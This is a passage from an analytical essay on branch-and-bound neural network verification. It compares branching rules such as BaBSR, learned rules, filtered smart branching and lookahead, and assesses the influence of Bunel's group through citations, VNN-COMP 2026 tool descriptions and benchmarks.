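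For training, Lu and Kumar measured the quality of a split by how far it moved the two new lower bounds towards zero, as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement. A value of 1 means the split settles both halves. They sorted the candidates into ten classes by this measure and penalised the model whenever it scored a candidate below one from a worse class. The model did not have to rank candidates within a class, since many splits are about equally good.

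If the model's choice achieves less than 20% of the possible improvement, the verifier uses BaBSR's choice instead. Lu and Kumar added this safeguard because the two halves of a poor split closely resemble their parent, so the model is likely to make the same mistake in both. A version with online tuning also adjusts the model slightly after each such failure, making it more likely to pick BaBSR's choice in similar cases.

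The comparison used image-classification networks and the same bounding method for all three rules. Each entry gives the average time, the average number of branches and the share of properties that timed out. The time limit was one hour for the first three rows and two hours for the others.

| Properties | BaBSR | Learned rule | Learned rule with online tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 467 easy | 545 s, 579, 0% | 273 s, 286, 0.2% | 209 s, 253, 0.2% |
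| 773 medium | 1,370 s, 1,405, 0% | 592 s, 583, 0.4% | 556 s, 502, 0.1% |
| 426 hard | 3,128 s, 2,494, 41.3% | 1,577 s, 995, 21.6% | 1,369 s, 814, 18.3% |
| 300 on a wider network | 4,137 s, 843, 0% | 2,368 s, 387, 12.7% | 2,179 s, 354, 9.5% |
| 250 on a deeper network | 4,016 s, 417, 0% | 2,309 s, 209, 4.8% | 2,220 s, 199, 4.0% |

The learned rule roughly halved both the time and the number of branches. It was trained only on the smaller network, mostly on easy properties, so the last two rows show that it transferred to larger networks of the same general type.

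However, Lu and Kumar had used BaBSR to select the test properties, running it repeatedly on each image to find a perturbation size at which the property was difficult but, as far as BaBSR could tell, not false. On the main network, they then classed a property as easy if BaBSR had solved it within 800 seconds, and as hard if it had needed more than 2,400. BaBSR therefore could not time out on the easy and medium properties, which makes the learned rule look worse by comparison. On the hard properties, the selection probably favors the learned rule. These properties were classed as hard because BaBSR was slow on them, so a different rule would tend to look faster even if it were no better in general. Some of the gap between 41.3% and 21.6% may come from this selection. The easy properties are more convincing evidence for the learned rule, because it took half as long as BaBSR even though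 they were selected for BaBSR being reasonably fast.

BaBSR also influenced the training. Strong branching was too slow to run on every candidate, so Lu and Kumar ran it only on those with high BaBSR scores and a random sample from each layer. The model therefore learned largely to choose among candidates that BaBSR already ranked highly, and BaBSR served as the fallback when the model failed. The experiment shows that learning can improve on BaBSR, but it doesn't show that a learned rule would work without BaBSR.

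Training also required a lot of computation. Generating the 23,881 training and validation examples one after another would take about 55 days, at about 200 seconds each.

### Filtered smart branching

De Palma and colleagues got similar gains without training. Their rule, filtered smart branching, uses BaBSR's scores only to shortlist candidates. They adjusted the bias term in those scores to favour splits that help both halves. In each layer, the rule shortlists the ReLU with the highest adjusted score and the one with the largest slack term. It then computes actual bounds for both halves of each candidate split by fast bound propagation, and chooses the split whose weaker half has the highest lower bound.

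The smallest test network has three layers of ReLUs, so there are at most six candidates to test. The rule is strong branching on a very short list, and it became practical because bound propagation is much faster than linear programming. De Palma and colleagues report that choosing a split took negligible time compared with bounding the subproblems. BaDNB and the faster version of beta-CROWN both use the rule.

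The direct comparison used 100 of Lu and Kumar's properties for each network, the same GPU bounding method throughout, and a one-hour limit.

| Network | BaBSR's rule | Learned rule | Filtered smart branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 823 s, 20% timeouts | 634 s, 14% | 546 s, 12% |
| Wide | 524 s, 11% | 275 s, 6% | 247 s, 6% |
| Deep | 234 s, 4% | 88 s, 1% | 32 s, 0% |

De Palma and colleagues retrained the learned rule for the new bounding method but left out online tuning, which they thought would help little. In the original experiments, tuning had cut average times by 4% to 23%. Filtered smart branching led by 14% on the Base network and 10% on the Wide network, so tuning might have closed those gaps. On the Deep network, the learned rule took almost three times as long as filtered smart branching, a gap that tuning would probably not have closed.

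On the Deep network, the adjusted score alone reduced the number of subproblems but raised the average time to 256 seconds. It tended to choose neurons in early layers, and after such a split the verifier had to recompute the ranges of more layers. Testing the shortlist with real bounds reduced the number of subproblems much further, to about a ninth of the number with BaBSR's rule.

### Adapting the rule to the bounds

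Both hand-made rules estimate gains under relaxations that treat each neuron separately. Ferrari and colleagues argued that such estimates could lead MN-BaB to choose poor splits, because it also uses constraints on several neurons jointly. Their alternative, active constraint scores, uses the multipliers the verifier has already tuned for those constraints. A positive multiplier means a constraint is affecting the bound. The rule adds up how strongly the bound depends on each neuron through all the joint constraints, then splits the neuron with the highest total. This needs no additional backward pass.

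They also introduced cost-adjusted branching, which divides a split's score by the estimated computation needed to bound the new subproblems. An early split therefore needs a larger estimated gain to justify the additional computation, which addresses the problem that slowed the adjusted BaBSR score. This method can be combined with any scoring rule.

On the less regularised of the two networks used to test its components, MN-BaB proved robustness for 47 of 100 images with BaBSR's rule, 45 with filtered smart branching, 51 with active constraint scores and 55 when it also adjusted those scores for the computation each split required. On the other network, the figures were 63, 64, 65 and 67. BaBSR's rule was not designed for MN-BaB's bounds, but it remained competitive in a wider comparison on eight networks. With the computation adjustment applied to both rules, active constraint scores did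 better than BaBSR on four networks and worse on four, most of them smaller or older benchmarks. Ferrari and colleagues suggest that the scores are more informative on larger networks because these have more active joint constraints.

Other researchers addressed its assumption that a split leaves other neurons unchanged. Ferrari and colleagues describe two rules from 2021. Henriksen and Lomuscio's rule also estimates a split's indirect effects, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio's rule chooses the neuron on which most others depend.

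### Looking two splits ahead

By July 2026, filtered smart branching was the standard rule in recent work, according to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The team included Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, who had developed Reluplex, and Huan Zhang, who worked on the CROWN verifiers. They describe filtered smart branching as a one-step lookahead, because it simulates a split and examines the result before committing to it, and they present a method that simulates two splits.

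The verifier first shortlists 10 or 15 neurons with a fast score. It simulates splitting each one, uses a simpler rule to choose a second split in each half, and evaluates the four resulting subproblems. It combines their scores to favour balanced progress. In one version, if a split fixes p other neurons on one side and q on the other, the score is pq/(p + q + 1). Fixing five on each side gives about 2.3, while fixing nine and one gives about 0.8. Since this takes longer than a one-step rule, the verifier does it only for roughly the first five levels of the search, where a bad choice does the most damage.

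The verifier can also keep results from the simulations. If a neuron's input is nonnegative in both halves of a simulated split, it is nonnegative throughout the original subproblem, so the verifier never needs to split that neuron there.

Davis and colleagues tested lookahead in two verifiers. In Marabou, which runs on CPUs and comes from the same line of research as Reluplex, adding lookahead to BaBSR's rule raised the number of problems solved on the NAP benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. This is the 57% increase reported in the abstract, but changing one depth setting from five to four or six reduced the total to 36. On NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, lookahead did not increase the number solved with BaBSR's rule, but raised it from 82 to 94 out of 120 with Marabou's own rule, Pseudo-Impact. On digit-recognition networks the changes were mostly small, and in two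 cases the verifier solved slightly fewer problems.

The other verifier was α,β-CROWN, the GPU tool that incorporates beta-CROWN and its successors. The baseline was filtered smart branching, and the gains were smaller but more consistent. Lookahead solved two more properties across six sets of image properties. On properties that the verifier proved by branch and bound, the average speed-up was between 15% and 24%. On most networks, looking ahead in only the first round worked nearly as well as looking ahead in the first five, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the first choices.

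### Learned rules since 2025

In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) continued the work on learned rules by using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. After each split, their program is penalized according to how many more splits are needed to finish that part of the search. Learning from scratch brought no overall improvement, so they first trained the program on the decisions of existing rules, including BaBSR. The program also takes BaBSR's score as an input.

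They tested it in Marabou on the aircraft networks. The learned rule solved 147 of 170 safety queries within the one-hour limit, compared with 145 for BaBSR's rule and 143 for Polarity, which favours neurons whose range is balanced around zero. Its average time was 693 seconds, about 10% less than either. On 2,970 robustness queries, it timed out on 122, compared with 176 for BaBSR and 144 for Polarity. These gains are modest, but the experiment may understate what learning can do, because all the rules used Pseudo-Impact for the first three splits, which matter most.

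The leading verifiers still rely mainly on hand-made rules. Davis and colleagues write that BaBSR became the default in many verifiers, and they identify filtered smart branching as the best existing rule in α,β-CROWN and Pseudo-Impact as the best in Marabou. The verifier in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) also uses a predefined rule, which extends an existing one. Davis and colleagues did not test lookahead against learned rules because, they say, learned rules need training in advance and tend to depend on the type of problem they were trained on. This is a serious drawback for a general-purpose tool, which has to handle new networks, but it matters less for verifying thousands of properties of one network, the case Swisa and Katz had in mind. Their training took about two hours per program, and they left transfer to other networks for future work.

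## Evidence of influence: citations, vocabulary and benchmarks

BaBSR became a default branching rule in many verifiers, so other developers clearly adopted at least one component from Bunel's group. It is harder to tell whether they also adopted the branch-and-bound framing. Citations show what later researchers say they took from the work, but researchers also cite out of habit. The vocabulary teams use for their tools shows how they think about verification, but not where they learned to think that way. Shared benchmarks can influence even researchers who ignore the framework, because they still try to do well on them.

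### What later papers cite the work for

A total citation count would combine citations made for largely unrelated purposes. Wang and colleagues, for example, cite the 2018 paper for the framework they follow, and again as an example of the slow verifiers, based on linear programs, that they want to replace. They cite the 2020 article mainly for BaBSR, which they use in one version of beta-CROWN and as a baseline for comparison. Bunel co-authored seven of the 49 works in their reference list, but two of these, one on semidefinite relaxations and one on training robust networks, have little to do with this framework.

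Beta-CROWN credits four works for the idea of splitting ReLUs and bounding each piece with a linear program: Bunel's 2018 paper, Lu and Kumar's learned rule, a 2020 verifier by Elena Botoeva and others, and Neurify, which two of beta-CROWN's authors had helped write.

Zhang and colleagues cite both papers by Bunel's group for what they call the "popular" branch-and-bound procedure. But their explanation of it doesn't depend on the 2018 framework. They start by writing the network as a mixed integer program, and the procedure follows when a solver branches on some of the zero-or-one variables and relaxes the rest. They add that general solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi use a similar strategy.

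The most explicit credit comes from Ferrari and colleagues at ETH Zurich, who cite Land and Doig's 1960 paper for the algorithm and the 2020 article for applying it successfully to neural networks. They write that early complete verifiers relied on general solvers and could handle only small networks. In their account, Bunel's group formulated the framework to overcome this limit, and a series of GPU-based branch-and-bound verifiers followed. This is some evidence of influence, because the ETH group already had a successful verifier of another kind, ERAN, and chose to put its joint constraints into a branch-and-bound search. Still, the account describes only the order of events, and the later verifiers could have come after the framework without depending on it.

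Lu and Kumar worked on branching alone because, they argue, a better branching rule can be combined with any bounding method within a general branch-and-bound framework. Both had co-written the journal article, so this shows how the framing shaped the Oxford group's own work. The framing also narrowed their comparisons. They note that several recent verifiers, including Marabou, were not explicitly formulated as branch and bound, and they compare their rule mainly with methods from the group's earlier article.

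### How competitors describe their tools

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces each team's description of its own tool, a small but useful sample of the field's vocabulary. The main track had 24 sets of problems. On each set the best tool received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so the maximum was 2,400.

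| Place | Tool | Score | Main terms in the team's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | bound propagation with branch and bound |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | several techniques, including branch and bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | abstract interpretation, with branch and bound |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | satisfiability solving with clause learning |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | star sets |
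| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | zonotopes, with input and neuron splitting |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | branch and bound |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | star sets |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | bound propagation without splitting |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | abstract execution with branch and bound |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | star sets |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | sampling in search of counterexamples |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | interval bounds with branch and bound |

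Six of the 13 teams, including the top three, name branch and bound. Agate's score is weak evidence about the method because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. The term also seems to be spreading. Of the six tools that were not in the 2025 results, four come from teams that use it.

Only the α,β-CROWN team cites a source for branch and bound itself, the 2018 paper by Bunel's group. The ACT team cites more recent work on how to explore the search tree, the Bright team cites papers on bound propagation, and the Vibecheck team calls its own branch-and-bound solver "maybe new". Researchers often stop citing an idea once everybody knows it, so the missing citations could mean the framing succeeded. But branch and bound was common knowledge long before 2018 among optimisation researchers, who would have had no reason to cite Bunel's group for it.

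Influence on Vibecheck is especially hard to trace. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also work on nnenum, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Ideas may have reached it through its developers, published code or the model's training data, and the description does not distinguish between these sources.

Bright comes closest to the original framing. Its developers, who include Botoeva, describe it as a "composable" branch-and-bound verifier, designed to let researchers easily add their own branching rules. Only its team uses branch and bound as the main label. The α,β-CROWN team introduces its verifier first as a bound propagation tool. The PyRAT team starts from abstract interpretation, a program analysis method that computes a guaranteed outer limit on the values a program can reach.

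NeuralSAT's developers use a different vocabulary, describing it as an implementation of DPLL(T), the scheme behind logic solvers such as Z3. One component chooses truth values, which in NeuralSAT represent whether each ReLU is active, and another checks whether the choices so far are consistent with the network. If they are not, the solver learns a clause that rules out the same conflict elsewhere in the search. Planet worked in much the same way, but Bunel's group left clause learning out of their algorithm.

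The rival description has not hurt NeuralSAT's results much. NeuralSAT came second in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). It fell to fourth in 2026, when it solved 2,637 problems to PyRAT's 2,679 but proved more properties true, 1,639 to 1,586. Ladner and colleagues list 94 NeuralSAT answers that were wrong or lacked a counterexample, and the rules deduct 150 points for a wrong answer but award only 10 for a right one. Both years' reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, while PyRAT moved from a CPU machine to one with a GPU. NeuralSAT's fall in rank is therefore weak evidence against clause learning.

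Some of the remaining tools use a closely related splitting method without calling it branch and bound, so a count of teams that use the term misses them. NNV, n2v and nnenum pass star sets through the network layer by layer. A star set describes a region by a centre, a set of directions and linear limits on how far the region extends along them. For an exact answer, these tools cut a set in two wherever it contains both positive and negative inputs to a ReLU, which is a ReLU split described geometrically. CORA splits both inputs and neurons, using zonotopes, a simpler kind of shape.

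SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much splitting matters. Konstantin Kaulen built it as a minimal baseline, with the same library of bounds as α,β-CROWN but no search over subproblems. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties true, compared with 1,982. The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and α,β-CROWN also has cutting planes and years of refinement. Still, one would expect a much larger gap in proofs, since only proofs have to cover the whole region.

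### Which test problems lasted

Lu and Kumar released their test problems hoping that other researchers would use them for comparisons. The set contained 2,216 properties of three networks, Base, Wide and Deep, which classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Later papers from the Oxford group used 100 properties per network, and the first VNN-COMP adopted the problems in 2020.

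The problems that Zhang and colleagues call oval20, after the Oxford group's tool OVAL, quickly became a standard test. Wang and colleagues compare beta-CROWN with ten earlier sets of results on these problems, and seven of the ten come from verifiers the Oxford group built. Anyone who used the benchmark was therefore likely to measure progress against branch-and-bound tools. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the benchmark "perfectly reflects" the progress of verifiers.

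The design of the set may also have favoured ReLU splitting. Lu and Kumar looked for perturbation sizes that left many ReLUs unstable, and the choice of split matters most on such problems. But the advantage was limited in the 2020 competition, where OVAL combined the group's GPU bounds with the learned branching rule and ERAN relied partly on mixed integer programming. On the Base network, OVAL averaged 662 seconds and ERAN 806, but OVAL timed out on 16% of the properties, compared with 5% for ERAN.

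On several established benchmarks, however, Ferrari and colleagues found that ERAN did better than all three branch-and-bound verifiers they tested, including their own. On one small digit-recognition network, ERAN verified 73.2% of the images, the maximum possible, while the other tools verified between 69.8% and 71.6%. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that researchers should test new verifiers on more accurate, less regularised networks, where their own method did best.

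A harder successor to oval20, oval21, appeared in the 2021 competition. The three best tools, including OVAL and α,β-CROWN, each verified 11 of oval21's 30 properties. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2022, on a new sample of 30 properties, α,β-CROWN verified 25 and MN-BaB verified 19. Neither benchmark is on the competition's 2026 list. Their influence was considerable but brief, since α,β-CROWN's developers had solved all of oval20 by 2022.

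The aircraft networks have stayed in use much longer. The main track in 2026 still included 45 ACAS Xu networks with 186 problems, and a secondary track added two new sets of ACAS Xu problems. But Katz and colleagues brought these networks into the field with their work on Reluplex, and Bunel's group only reused them.

Two of the group's own data sets were less widely adopted. PCAMNIST, from the 2018 paper, consists of small networks trained on digits, whose depth, width and number of inputs can be varied one at a time. Bunel and colleagues added TwinStream in 2020 to study how bounding and branching affect each other. Neither is on the 2026 competition list, and neither appears in the main experiments on beta-CROWN, GCP-CROWN or MN-BaB. Both were built to isolate the causes of difficulty, so they are useful for diagnosis but less attractive for showing that a verifier can handle realistic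 networks.

One new benchmark in the 2026 competition uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP, a method for making networks robust and easier to verify that Alessandro De Palma, Bunel and others published in 2024. The benchmark's designers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. They then picked 60 properties of varying difficulty, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve. They therefore used a leading branch-and-bound verifier to judge difficulty, as with BaBSR in 2019. The networks, however, come from Bunel's research on training and owe little to his branch-and-bound framing of verification.

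### Whether verifiers would have developed this way anyway

Researchers who used Gurobi for verification were already relying on branch and bound. Bunel and colleagues asked how much a purpose-built solver could improve on a general one, and others who knew integer programming could have asked the same question.

At least one other team was already building branch-and-bound solvers. In 2018, Shiqi Wang, Suman Jana and three co-authors published ReluVal and Neurify. As Bunel and colleagues describe them, ReluVal splits input ranges and bounds each piece by carrying linear expressions through the layers, while Neurify splits ReLUs and calls a linear programming solver. Both use gradients to choose the split. Neither has a particular search order, but both have a branching rule and a bounding method that fit the later framework.

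Wang and Jana later co-wrote Fast-and-Complete, beta-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. Two of the people behind the leading verifier therefore had experience with splitting before they combined it with CROWN's bounds, and may not have needed Bunel's group to suggest it. The Oxford paper could still have influenced them, since its first version came out in November 2017, before either tool was published. But Neurify and the renamed Oxford paper appeared at the same conference, which suggests that several researchers were developing similar methods at about the same time.

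Without specialised branch-and-bound verifiers, researchers could also have kept their general solvers and given them better bounds. Zhang and colleagues tested this option by giving Gurobi tight neuron ranges from bound propagation. On the Base network, Gurobi timed out on 3% of the properties, the same share as beta-CROWN, but took 336 seconds on average, compared with 118 for beta-CROWN. On oval21, it verified 15 properties, four more than any tool in the 2021 competition. It did worse on some larger networks, including one where it verified 27% of the images, compared with 46.5% for beta-CROWN. General solvers might therefore have remained competitive for a while, but researchers working on larger networks would still have had a strong reason to build a specialised search.

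The case for the framing rests more on its separation of branching from bounding than on the algorithm itself. Wang and colleagues treat branching rules as largely independent of the bounding method, and they ran their new bounds with two rules from the Oxford group, BaBSR and filtered smart branching. Zhang and colleagues kept filtered smart branching and changed the bounds again. Neither team had to design a branching rule to test its main idea. They could have used Neurify's gradient scores, but Neurify had solved none of the easy digit-recognition properties on which BaBSR did well. The separation also made experiments more informative, because researchers could hold one part fixed and measure the effect of changing the other.

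GPU verifiers that split ReLUs would probably have appeared by the early 2020s even without Bunel's framing, though perhaps with weaker branching rules at first and fewer comparisons of individual components. Other teams demonstrably used BaBSR, filtered smart branching and the CIFAR-10 problems, so the evidence of direct influence is stronger for these than for the general description of verification as branch and bound.

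The framing may also have delayed the adoption of clause learning, which it left out. BICCOS brought a form of clause learning to the CROWN verifiers only in 2024. Clause learning is difficult to run on GPUs, which may explain part of the delay, but by 2023 it was already central to NeuralSAT, whose developers had started from satisfiability solving.
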